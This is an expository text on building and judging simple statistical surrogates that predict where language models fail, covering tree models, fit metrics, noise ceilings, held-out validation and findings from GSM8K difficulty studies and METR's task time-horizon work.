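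A researcher can instead build the requirement into the formula. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses measurement layouts, models in which a researcher specifies how each ability is compared with its demand and how the partial results combine. If success requires meeting every demand, and each demand has its own logistic curve, the probabilities are multiplied, so the chance of success might be 0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.07. The model stays readable, but only if the researcher knows the right way to combine the demands.

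The same problem can arise with only two features. A hypothetical network is tested on 400 questions, divided equally into four types. It can handle questions that need a long chain of steps or an outside fact, but not questions that need both. The table gives its success rates and the best fit of each of three models (all figures are invented or calculated from invented ones).

| Type of question | Actual rate | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
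|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no outside fact | 90% | 105% | 97% | 90% |
| Short, outside fact | 90% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Long, no outside fact | 90% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Long, outside fact | 30% | 45% | 37% | 30% |

According to both regressions, length alone and needing an outside fact alone each hurt performance, which is false. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A regression can represent this interaction if the researcher adds the product of the two features, which is 1 only when the question is long and needs an outside fact. It is hard to know which products to add, because eighteen features form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three.

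Tešić and colleagues object that logistic coefficients depend on the mix of tasks in the test, while a system's capability shouldn't. If the formula were exactly right, changing the mix would affect how precisely the coefficients could be estimated, but not the values they approach with more data. When the formula omits an interaction, as in the example, the mix affects those values too. If few questions were long and also needed a fact, the estimated effects of both features would be small. Few surrogates have exactly the right formula, so the objection usually applies in practice.

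### How a decision tree splits

A decision tree finds such interactions without the analyst having to specify them. It starts with all the instances in one group and tries every feature and every possible cut-off, such as "more than five steps". For each candidate split, it measures how mixed the results are in the two resulting groups. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the group's success rate. This is 0 if all results in a group are the same and 0.5 if half are successes. The algorithm makes the split with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size, then repeats this within each group. It stops when the groups become too small or another split would reduce impurity too little. The prediction for an instance is the success rate of its final group, called a leaf. For continuous scores, the spread of the scores within each group replaces the Gini impurity.

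In the example, the overall success rate is 75% and the impurity is 0.375. Splitting the questions by whether they need an outside fact gives a 90% success rate for those that don't and 60% for those that do, which lowers the average impurity to 0.33. Splitting the 90% group again would not lower it further. Splitting the 60% group by length gives a 90% rate for short questions and 30% for long ones, which lowers the average impurity to 0.24. The finished tree has three leaves, and a reader can state it in one sentence: the network succeeds 90% of the time, except on long questions that need an outside fact, where it succeeds 30% of the time.

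Splitting by length first would have worked equally well. When two features are nearly tied in real data, a few questions can determine which one the tree splits on first, so the top feature isn't necessarily the most important. Trees can also miss an interaction because they choose one split at a time. If the network did well on questions with both properties or neither, and badly on those with exactly one, splitting on either property first would not improve the fit, and the algorithm might stop without splitting.

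A tree also makes the same prediction for every input in a leaf. A leaf for "more than eight steps" gives the same prediction for nine steps as for thirty, while a logistic curve keeps falling as the number of steps grows. Neither is reliable beyond the range of the data.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often several hundred, which makes it more stable than a single tree. For each tree, the algorithm draws instances at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. About 63% of the original instances appear in each sample, some more than once. The algorithm then grows a large tree on the sample, considering only a random selection of the features at each split.

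Averaging works because different trees make different errors. If each of B trees has a variance of s² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s² / B

Adding trees shrinks the second part towards zero but leaves the first part unchanged. The algorithm therefore restricts the features considered at each split, which makes the trees less alike and so lowers ρ. The instances left out of a tree's sample can be used to test that tree, as long as the sampling keeps all rows for one question together.

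Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but grows them in sequence. It starts from a constant, usually the average score, and calculates the error that remains for every instance. It fits a small tree to these errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats:

new prediction = old prediction + ν × (tree fitted to the remaining errors)

The fraction ν is the learning rate, often 0.1 or less. In the example, the starting prediction is 75% for every question, which is 45 points too high for long questions that need an outside fact. The first tree fits this gap, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction falls by 4.5 points to 70.5%. Each later round removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after twenty rounds the prediction is about 35%. For right-or-wrong scores, the algorithm makes the same kind of correction to the log-odds. With too many rounds the model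 fits chance patterns, so researchers usually stop when predictions on separate data no longer improve.

The size of the trees controls which interactions boosting can find. A tree with a single split uses only one feature, so adding such trees together gives one curve per feature, with no interactions. A reader can plot these curves, which can bend or drop suddenly, unlike the straight lines of a linear regression. Trees with two levels of splits can also represent interactions between pairs of features.

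### When is a forest still simple?

A forest of 500 trees with 100 leaves each contains 50,000 rules, too many for a person to read. Tešić and colleagues likewise criticize XGBoost, a popular implementation of gradient boosting, because it doesn't by itself show how features influence the result. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, however, call a model trained on readable demand levels a "simple assessor". Both views are reasonable because they concern different things. A person can understand and check the inputs of a forest that uses steps and outside facts, and the forest takes very little computation to run compared with a language model, but a person can't follow how it gets from those inputs to a prediction.

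Under a stricter test, a model is simple only if someone could work out a prediction by hand and say which features were responsible. The two-feature logistic regression and a tree with three leaves pass this test, but a forest does not. The type of model is a poor guide to simplicity, because a regression also fails if it has hundreds of terms, like the 423-term quadratic model in the auction study.

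It makes sense to fit both a logistic regression and a forest and compare them on held-out instances. If they predict equally well, the regression is the better explanation. If the forest is clearly better, the regression probably lacks an interaction or a nonlinear effect, which the researcher can look for and add. In the example above, one extra term would make the regression as accurate as the forest. If no short list of terms does this, the forest can still be useful for prediction, but readers will have to rely on summaries of it, such as importance scores. A small tree fitted to the forest's predictions is another summary, though it may leave out the patterns that made the forest more accurate.

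Flexible models can also learn implausible patterns. Tešić and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts success at low and high demand but failure in between. Some boosting software can prevent this by requiring that predicted success never rises as a chosen feature increases. This constraint is sensible for a rating of how much reasoning a question needs, but not for the question's word count, since the longer questions in a benchmark may come from an easier task.

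## What counts as a good fit?

Comparing a regression with a forest requires a measure of how well each one predicts. Researchers use several measures, and a surrogate can do well on one and badly on another. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing the scores of a trivial prediction and the best possible prediction.

### Measures for success rates and error sizes

R² measures how much of the difference between instances the surrogate accounts for. It compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a baseline that predicts the average score every time:

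R² = 1 − Σ(score − prediction)² / Σ(score − average score)²

Suppose a network's success rates on four questions are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.6. A surrogate that predicts 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 is off by 0.1 each time, so its squared errors add up to 0.04. A baseline that predicts the average for every question has squared errors that add up to 0.40, so the surrogate's R² is 1 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.90. Predicting 0.9 for all four questions would give an R² of −0.9, because its squared errors add up to 0.76, which is more than the baseline's.

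The mean absolute error is how far off the prediction is on average, in the units of the score. It is 0.1 for this surrogate and 0.3 for the baseline. Another surrogate might predict the first three scores exactly and miss the last by 0.4. Its mean absolute error would also be 0.1, but its R² would be only 0.60, because squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones with the same total.

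Some studies report the correlation between predictions and scores instead. For a linear regression, the squared correlation equals R² on the data used for fitting, but *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) shows that this relation does not hold on held-out data. In the example, where the rates are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a surrogate that predicts half of each rate has a correlation of 1 but an R² of −0.15.

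### Measures for right-or-wrong scores

Accuracy is the share of instances on which the surrogate predicts the correct outcome, usually by treating any probability above 0.5 as a predicted success. It is misleading when most outcomes are the same. If a network answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a surrogate that always predicts success has 90% accuracy but never identifies a failure. A surrogate that flags 15 questions as likely failures, including 8 of the 10 real ones, is more useful, but its accuracy is only 91%.

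Macro-F1 shows the difference better, because it gives both outcomes equal weight however common they are. For each outcome one calculates:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions of the outcome / (times predicted + times it occurred)

and then averages the two values. The constant surrogate has an F1 of 0.95 for successes and 0 for failures, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. The other has 0.95 and 0.64, which average 0.79.

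Macro-F1 still depends on how often the network succeeds, so scores are hard to compare between a network that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds half the time. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, recommends considering macro recall, which doesn't depend on the success rate. Macro recall is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the surrogate correctly identifies. A surrogate that always predicts the same outcome gets 0.5, and the surrogate that flags 15 questions gets 0.86. Opitz also warns that researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two formulas, whose results can differ by up to 0.5.

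### Ranking and calibration

Unlike these other measures for right-or-wrong scores, AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, because it only measures how often the surrogate gives a success a higher probability than a failure. Suppose three questions that the network answered correctly have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that it got wrong have 0.6 and 0.2. The success has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

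Calibration error measures how closely the predicted probabilities match observed success rates. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual formula for the expected calibration error (ECE). The predictions are sorted into bins, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed success rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a surrogate predicts 0.9 for 60 questions and 0.3 for another 40, and the network gets 75% of the first group and 25% of the second right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

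A surrogate can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a network answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a surrogate predicts a success probability of 0.98 for each of those and 0.90 for each of the rest, the surrogate's AUROC is 1. But its predictions average 94% when the network's actual success rate is 50%, and someone who trusts the network on every question rated above 0.8 would accept all 50 wrong answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.44 if both groups fall into one bin and 0.46 if they fall into separate bins. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a case with the opposite bias, in which AUROC is perfect but no estimated probability exceeds 0.001.

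A low ECE alone is no better evidence of a good fit. If the network answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, a surrogate that predicts 0.5 for every question has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't separate the questions the network gets right from those it gets wrong. The ECE estimate is also noisy. In a bin of 20 questions with a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate will be off by about 9 percentage points on average by chance.

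The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both properties. It is 0.25 for the constant prediction and 0.41 for the surrogate that ranks perfectly, where lower is better. On single right-or-wrong results it is closely related to R²:

R² = 1 − Brier score / (m(1 − m)), where m is the average success rate

If the ranking is good, a researcher can often fix the calibration by fitting a rising curve from predicted to observed rates on separate data. This can't fix a bad ranking, because a rising curve keeps the instances in the same order. Good ranking is therefore the more basic requirement for explaining what makes inputs hard. Calibration is essential when someone uses the probabilities to decide which questions to give to the network.

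Pacchiardi and colleagues measured both in their benchmark of predictors, which took numerical summaries of each question's text as inputs. Most predictors were close to chance. Only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7 or a rescaled Brier score of 0.15. The rescaled score is 0 for predicting the average and 1 for perfect prediction. Gradient-boosted trees did worse on it than logistic regression, which Pacchiardi and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration.

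### Why there is no universal threshold

Whether an AUROC of 0.7 is good depends on what was possible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of predicting a direction of movement with 55% accuracy. For share prices this would be a striking success, and for the planets it would be a failure. They propose to judge a model by its completeness:

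completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

In one case, 179 students stated the lowest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. A standard psychological model with four parameters lowered the mean squared error from 103.81 to 67.38, a reduction of 35%. But students disagreed about the same lottery, so no prediction based on the lottery alone could match them all. The best such prediction, the average answer for each lottery, had an error of 65.58. The model therefore achieved 95% of the improvement possible with that information.

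A performance surrogate should at least beat the baseline, which is the score from always predicting the average (for R²) or the most common outcome (for accuracy), or 0.5 for AUROC. It should also beat the stricter baseline of a surrogate that uses only nuisance features, meaning properties such as length and guessability that predict the score without describing what the task demands. Guessability matters because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, but almost no questions that require a written number. If a surrogate with rated demands, length and the number of options has an R² of 0.30, and one with only length and the number of options has 0.22, the ratings added 0.08, and claims about the demands should rest on that difference.

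### The ceiling set by noise

The score is partly random, so even a surrogate that predicted each question's true success rate exactly would miss some of the variation. The total variance is the variance between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to one question, a standard result that Wang (2025) applies to language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The second term is the part such a surrogate would miss.

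Let pᵢ be the true success rate on question i, and let the score be the share of successes in k independent runs. One run has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging k runs divides it by k. Across all questions, then:

observed variance = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) / k

The best possible surrogate predicts pᵢ exactly. It accounts for the first term and none of the second, so its R² is:

ceiling = Var(p) / observed variance

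Nobody observes the true rates, but the mean and standard deviation of the observed ones are enough to estimate Var(p). The average of p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) − Var(p), where m is the mean success rate. Substituting this and writing V for the observed variance gives:

Var(p) = (kV − m(1 − m)) / (k − 1)

In *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024) ran Llama2-13B five times on each of the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found a mean success rate of 0.3724 with a standard deviation of 0.3681. They don't give a noise ceiling, but one can calculate it from these two numbers.

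The formula needs the standard deviation across questions. The paper's table doesn't specify whether it reports this or the standard deviation of overall accuracy between runs, but the paper's other counts can be used to tell. Llama2-13B solved 188 questions every time and never solved 480 others. Given the mean, the standard deviation across questions must be between about 0.34 and 0.39, whatever happened on the remaining questions. The standard deviation between runs would be only about 0.01.

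The calculation goes as follows:

- The observed variance V is 0.3681², or 0.1355.
- m(1 − m) is 0.3724 × 0.6276, or 0.2337.
- Var(p) is (5 × 0.1355 − 0.2337) / 4, or 0.1109.
- The ceiling for five-run averages is 0.1109 / 0.1355, or 0.82.
- A single run has a variance of m(1 − m), so its ceiling is 0.1109 / 0.2337, or 0.47.

The same numbers give the ceiling for other numbers of runs:

| Runs per question | Highest possible R² |
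|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.96 |

A surrogate's R² can therefore vary greatly with the number of runs averaged. If its predictions score 0.30 against single runs, they would score about 0.52 against five-run averages. Readers need to know the number of runs to interpret a reported R².

The calculation assumes that runs are independent. If a provider stored an answer and returned it again, repeated runs would agree too often and the estimated ceiling would be too high. The calculation also treats everything that stays constant between runs as predictable, including grading errors, such as a program marking the same correct answer wrong each time.

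Ceilings differ between networks on the same questions, so equal R² values do not mean that the features explain two networks equally well. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, the single-run ceiling, which is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between problems, ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. An R² of 0.55 would be almost the maximum for Gemini 3 Flash but little more than half the maximum for Qwen-Turbo.

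The formula with p(1 − p) applies only to scores that are either right or wrong. For other scores, such as error sizes, a researcher can split the runs into two halves, average each instance's scores within each half, and calculate the correlation r between the halves across instances. The ceiling on R² for the average of all runs is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.70 gives a ceiling of 0.82.

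*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) applied this method to the related question of which maths problems a language model gets better at through further training. The outcome was the gain in success rate, so the noise included differences between training runs as well as between answers. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight training runs agreed closely, and the ceiling on R² was 0.89. A language model labelled the problems by readable properties, including topic, number of solution steps and need for a key insight. A predictor trained on all these labels captured 2% of the explainable variance.

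The ceiling rules out random training results as the cause of this failure, because the runs agreed on which problems improved. Duan concludes that the improvement shared across runs depends on how the original model behaves on a problem, not on what the problem looks like. This is plausible, but the analysis covered fewer than 200 problems, which is few for learning the effects of that many labels.

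### The ceiling set by a flexible predictor

The noise ceiling is the score of a surrogate that predicts every true success rate exactly, which may be impossible from any description of the question. A more realistic benchmark is the best flexible predictor trained on the same inputs as the surrogate, even if it is too complex to interpret. If this predictor beats the surrogate on held-out instances, the inputs contain a signal that the surrogate misses.

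In Srivatsa and Kochmar's results, always predicting the most common outcome would be right for 71.9% of the questions that Llama2-13B always or never solved. A random forest using readable features reached 76.7%, and RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the text of the questions and their worked solutions, reached 81.6%. The readable features therefore provided about half of RoBERTa's improvement from the same material. These accuracies exclude the questions that Llama2-13B solved only sometimes, which were about half of the test set.

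This second ceiling is only a lower bound on what is achievable. For another network, MetaMath-13B, RoBERTa reached 70.1%, below both the random forest (74.4%) and always predicting the most common outcome (71.6%). A flexible predictor may need more data than a simple one, so its failure to do better doesn't show that the features are complete. If it does do better, it may have learned to recognise the source of a question, so its advantage needs to be checked within a single source. If the advantage remains, reading the instances on which the two predictors disagree most is a good way to find a missing feature.

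When the features take only a few values, a table of average scores can show whether the surrogate lacks a feature or has the wrong form. For each combination of feature values, the table's prediction is the average score in the fitting data. Fudenberg and colleagues used such a table for the lotteries. With enough instances per combination, no model that uses only those features can predict better. If the table clearly beats a regression on the same features, the regression lacks a curve or an interaction. If the two perform equally well but fall far below the noise ceiling, the surrogate lacks a feature.

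### Which instances to hold out

What a held-out fit estimates depends on how the researcher splits the data.

| Split | What stays together | What the held-out fit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All runs of one instance | Fit on new instances from the same mix |
| Grouped | All instances from one template, source text or set of paraphrases | Fit on new templates or texts |
| Leave-one-task-out | All instances of one task or benchmark | Fit on a task the surrogate has never seen |

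In cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into parts, for example ten, fits the surrogate on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test set. This works with all three kinds of split. If the researcher also uses the test results to choose among many surrogates, the chosen surrogate's score will be too high, because it scored best partly by luck. The final estimate should then come from instances that were not used to make the choice.

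A random split is legitimate when future inputs will come from the same mix as the current ones. Fudenberg and colleagues used one to study how people play simple games, with observations of the same game in both the training and test sets, because they wanted to know how much of the variation in those games a theory captured. Two of them had earlier kept each game entirely in one set or the other, to test how well a model extrapolates to a new game. For surrogates, the random split is usually the easiest of the three tests, so a claim about what makes questions hard in general needs one of the other two.

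Pooling tasks can also inflate R². If two tasks of equal size have average success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and the rates within each task have a variance of 0.03, the difference between the tasks adds a variance of 0.09. A surrogate that predicts only each task's average then has an R² of 0.09 / 0.12, or 0.75, although it explains nothing about why one question in a task is harder than another. Reporting R² within each task as well would reveal this. On a task left out of the fitting, R² also depends on whether the baseline is that task's own average or the average of the fitting data. The task's own average is the stricter baseline, since nobody would know it in advance.

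### In-sample and held-out R²

An R² calculated on the data used for fitting is always too high, because fitting adapts the coefficients to chance patterns. A linear regression fitted to 65 scores using 18 columns of random numbers has an average R² of 0.28 on those scores. On new instances, its predictions would be less accurate than predicting the average score every time.

Tipton gives a formula for the held-out R² to expect from a linear regression when each instance in turn is left out:

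expected held-out R² ≈ (nψ − 1) / (n − 1), where ψ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²)(p + 1) / ((n − p − 1)D)

Here n is the number of instances, p the number of features, and ρ² the share of the variance that the features would explain with unlimited data. D is 1 when all instances influence the fit equally and lower when a few unusual ones dominate.

The regression on pupils' word problems that had an R² of 0.73 used eighteen variables and 65 problems. Correcting for the number of variables gives an estimate of 0.62 for ρ², from which the formula predicts a held-out R² of about 0.46, even with D at its best value of 1. For the original six-variable model, which had an R² of 0.45, the same steps give a held-out R² of about 0.32. The larger model probably still predicted better, but both of its estimates are biased upward because the calculations don't account for dropping badly fitting problems or choosing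 variables by how well they fit.

Ranking one study's in-sample 0.73 above another's held-out 0.50 would therefore be a mistake, because the first measures how closely a formula matches known results and the second measures how well it predicts unknown ones. The gap between in-sample and held-out scores shrinks with more instances. With eighteen features and 65 instances, the features must explain about 30% of the variance before the regression can be expected to predict better than the average does. With 1,000 instances, about 2% is enough.

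The value of D can matter too. In Tipton's simulations with 100 instances and ten features, skewed features lowered D to about 0.75, and skewed features that also correlated with each other lowered it to 0.55. Word counts and step counts are often skewed by a few very long questions. Taking their logarithm before fitting is an easy remedy.

### How certain is the fit?

A held-out fit is an estimate from a limited number of instances. The random forest's 76.7% comes from 668 questions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 73.5% to 79.9%. Always predicting the most common outcome gives 71.9%, just below that interval. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Duan's study, the best signal available before training was the success rate of a larger model from the same family. It captured 0.30 of the explainable variance across 127 problems, with a wide interval of 0.19 to 0.48.

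The usual way to get such an interval is the bootstrap, in which one resamples the test questions with replacement, recalculates the R², and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If questions were run more than once, all runs of a question have to be drawn together. Zhou and colleagues found that treating repeated runs as separate evidence made their intervals for a network's accuracy about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems. When the test leaves out whole tasks, one resamples tasks instead of questions, and eight tasks give a very uncertain estimate however many questions they contain.

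This procedure keeps the fitted surrogate fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from fitting it on one particular sample. Refitting the surrogate on resampled data includes that uncertainty too. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) provides a standard error for R² and tests of whether R² exceeds zero and whether it differs between two surrogates.

To compare two surrogates, one should calculate the difference in fit on each resampled set of questions. Overlapping intervals don't show that the surrogates are equally good, because both tend to do badly on the same questions, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. Wang shows that comparing two language models task by task on 164 programming tasks, and averaging repeated runs, reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

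### What a low R² permits one to say

Suppose a surrogate has a held-out R² of 0.20. Its meaning depends on the two ceilings:

| Noise ceiling | R² of the best flexible predictor | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | The surrogate explains most of what anyone could explain. More runs per question would show this more clearly. |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | The inputs contain a strong signal that the features or the surrogate's form miss. |
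| 0.90 | 0.22 | The network's results are stable, but neither predictor can tell from the inputs why. |

In the last case, the cause may be something that can't be seen in the question, such as whether a similar question was in the network's training data. There may also have been too few instances for either predictor to learn the pattern. The high noise ceiling shows that the network fails on the same questions each time, so its failures aren't random.

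A feature's association with the score can also be real when R² is low, as with crossing a ten in the primary-school sums. The researcher can report it with its interval, as long as nobody takes it as a general explanation of the network's successes and failures.

Christoph Molnar gives similar advice about output surrogates in the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. In one of his examples, a small decision tree imitates a random forest that predicts cervical cancer, but its R² is low, and he warns against over-interpreting the tree when drawing conclusions about the forest. He leaves open whether a surrogate needs an R² of 50%, 80% or 99% to be trustworthy. He also points out that a surrogate can match the original closely on one part of the data and poorly on another. A respectable overall R² for a performance surrogate therefore doesn't justify interpreting every branch of a tree,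 and a poor one may hide a group of questions that the surrogate predicts well. Checking the fit separately for short and long questions, or for each task, shows which parts of the explanation the data support.

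## What have such studies found about what makes inputs hard?

The most consistent finding is that networks fail more often on inputs that take more work, whether researchers measure that work in arithmetic operations or in hours of a programmer's time. Studies agree much less on how much of the variation in performance the amount of work explains and on what else matters.

### School maths problems

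Srivatsa and Kochmar, who did the GSM8K study in the noise-ceiling example, suspected that complicated wording, complicated mathematics and a need for outside knowledge make a word problem hard for a language model. They gave each test question five times to each of four open models: Llama2 in two sizes, Mistral-7B, and MetaMath-13B, which had extra training on maths questions.

Nine of their 23 features describe the wording, such as the length of the question, the number of noun phrases and the depth of the grammatical trees. Thirteen describe the mathematics, such as how often the worked solution adds or multiplies. The last counts numbers in the solution that come from neither the question nor an earlier step, such as the 100 cents in a dollar. Eleven of the 23 require the worked solution, so these surrogates can't forecast failures on new questions.

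For each network, Srivatsa and Kochmar fitted a logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest on GSM8K's training questions. These surrogates predicted whether the network would solve a test question in all five runs or in none. Because one outcome was often much rarer, they duplicated random examples of it until both were equally common in the fitting data. The table compares the random forest with always predicting the more common outcome (calculated from the paper's counts) and with RoBERTa, which took the full text of the question and solution as input.

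| Network | Accuracy: commonest outcome | Accuracy: random forest | Accuracy: RoBERTa | Macro-F1: commonest outcome | Macro-F1: random forest | Macro-F1: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.816 | 0.418 | 0.724 | 0.771 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.601 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.738 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.440 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| MetaMath-13B | 0.716 | 0.744 | 0.701 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.415 |

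The forest's highest accuracy, 0.814 for Mistral-7B, was one of its smallest improvements over predicting the same outcome for every question. Mistral-7B never solved 78% of its test questions, so the improvement was only three points. The forest's lowest accuracy, 0.717 for Llama2-70B, was an improvement of almost twelve points. With 516 test questions for Mistral-7B and 737 for MetaMath-13B, an improvement of three points could easily be chance.

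The surrogates look better on macro-F1, partly because of the duplication. Fitting a surrogate to equally common outcomes lowers its accuracy somewhat but helps it identify more of the rarer outcome. The logistic regression for Llama2-13B, for example, had an accuracy of 0.707, worse than the constant prediction, but a macro-F1 of 0.686. The forest beat the regression by three to six points of macro-F1 on every network except MetaMath-13B, so some features probably have curved effects or interact. All these scores may be slightly too high, since Srivatsa and Kochmar chose the surrogates' settings using 15% of the test questions.

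Among the questions MetaMath-13B either always or never solved, it always solved 95% in the training set but only 72% in the test set. For the other three networks, the two shares were within three percentage points of each other. The gap is probably because MetaMath-13B's extra training included GSM8K's training questions or close variants of them. If so, its surrogates were fitted to questions the network had already been trained on, which are a poor guide to which new questions it will fail. RoBERTa's macro-F1 of 0.415 is about what predicting success every time would give. The three simple surrogates may have done little better. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.549 to 0.686 in the paper's main results, but the separate F1 values for successes and failures in its appendix average only 0.42 to 0.46.

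All these results leave out the questions that a network solved only sometimes, which made up between 44% and 61% of the test set. The remaining questions are probably easier to classify because they lie at the extremes, though some are less extreme than they look. If a network's true success rate on a question is 80%, it will solve that question in all five attempts about a third of the time.

### Which features mattered?

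Srivatsa and Kochmar ranked the features by importance in each surrogate and averaged the ranks. The number of noun phrases came first, with an average rank of 1.2 out of 23. Several mathematical features came next, including how often the solution repeats its most frequent operation and how rare the numbers are. Rare words, a high reading level and the need for outside knowledge were also in the top ten.

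An importance rank has no sign, so it can't show whether a feature makes questions harder or easier. The paper concludes that questions with many and diverse operations are especially hard. But it defines diversity as the number of different operations divided by the total number of operations. A solution with a single addition has a diversity of 1, the highest possible, while one with four additions and a multiplication has a diversity of only 0.4. It's plausible that questions with many operations are harder, but the conclusion about diversity doesn't follow from the ranking.

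The paper also looks for the cut-off at which each feature makes the largest difference. Llama2-70B's success rate was 44 percentage points lower on questions with more than 47 noun phrases, but very few questions have that many. The average is 18, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Choosing the cut-off that gives the largest difference also exaggerates the difference.

Longer questions often involve more mathematics, so Srivatsa and Kochmar tried to separate the two by sorting the training questions into 100 clusters with similar mathematical features and looking at the effect of wording within clusters. In one cluster of 62 questions, the rank correlation between length in words and success was −0.43. In another, with 27 questions, the correlation between grammatical depth and success was −0.64. This is a sensible way to control for the mathematics, but the paper reports only five correlations,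 from four clusters, out of a possible 900 (100 clusters times nine wording features). Readers need to see the other 895 to judge whether these five are typical.

The most useful group of features also varied by network. Mathematical features alone worked best for Llama2-13B, while the outside-knowledge group was enough for Mistral-7B. The paper gives no intervals for these comparisons, so some of the variation may be noise, but adding more groups didn't reliably help.

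### Newer networks and harder variants

These four networks are now mainly of historical interest. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, tested five models up to GPT-5 on 287 word problems and found that the most recent ones solved standard problems almost perfectly. That leaves little variation in performance on standard problems for a surrogate to explain.

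Making the problems more extreme brings the variation back. Strohmaier and colleagues review several modified versions of GSM8K. Larger numbers reduced a GPT-3 model's success rate from 19.7% to 5.0%. Long irrelevant descriptions reduced GPT-4o-mini's from about 93% to about 80%. In one set that chained ten problems together, each requiring the previous answer, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 97% to 50%. If GPT-4o had solved each problem independently 97% of the time, it would have completed 74% of the chains, so chaining seems to add some difficulty beyond the accumulation of separate errors.

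Recent models still had trouble with problems whose real-world context matters or makes no sense. A classic example of the first kind is working out how many 1-metre planks Steve can get from four 2.5-metre planks. Simple arithmetic gives ten, but the right answer is eight, because the leftover half-metre pieces can't be joined. None of the 23 features would mark this problem as unusual.

### How long the task takes a person

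The best-known surrogate of this kind has only one feature, the time a skilled person needs to complete a software task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it to predict whether an AI agent (a language model with tools for running code) will complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading program thirty times faster.

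The researchers paid professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. They ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. So an agent with a horizon of one hour would succeed on about 80% of twelve-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

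The time a task takes a person predicts models' success very well by the standards of this field. Kwa and colleagues regressed the average success rate of all the models on the logarithm of human time and report an R² of 0.83 in one place and about 0.80 in another. Some of this fit comes from the study's design, because averaging over many models and runs removes most of the noise and the R² is in-sample. The tasks also fall into two very different groups. Models from GPT-4 onwards solved 97% to 100% of the tasks that take a person less than a minute, but at most 65% of those in the main set of longer tasks. As with pooled benchmarks, this difference between groups raises the R² without explaining why one two-hour task is harder than another.

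Task length leaves much of a model's performance unexplained. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve predicts roughly 50% success on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. That prediction is right on average but wrong for most individual tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

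Kwa and colleagues also checked whether different models had trouble with the same tasks. The correlation between two models' success rates across tasks averaged about 0.7. It was still 0.38 after they removed the part of the success rates predicted by how long tasks take humans, so something besides that time makes certain tasks hard for many models.

### Messy tasks

One candidate is what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They rated the longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no properties common in real work, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, unclear scoring or no way to check the answer. Each additional property lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from how long the task takes humans. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variance in these deviations from the predicted rate (R² = 0.25).

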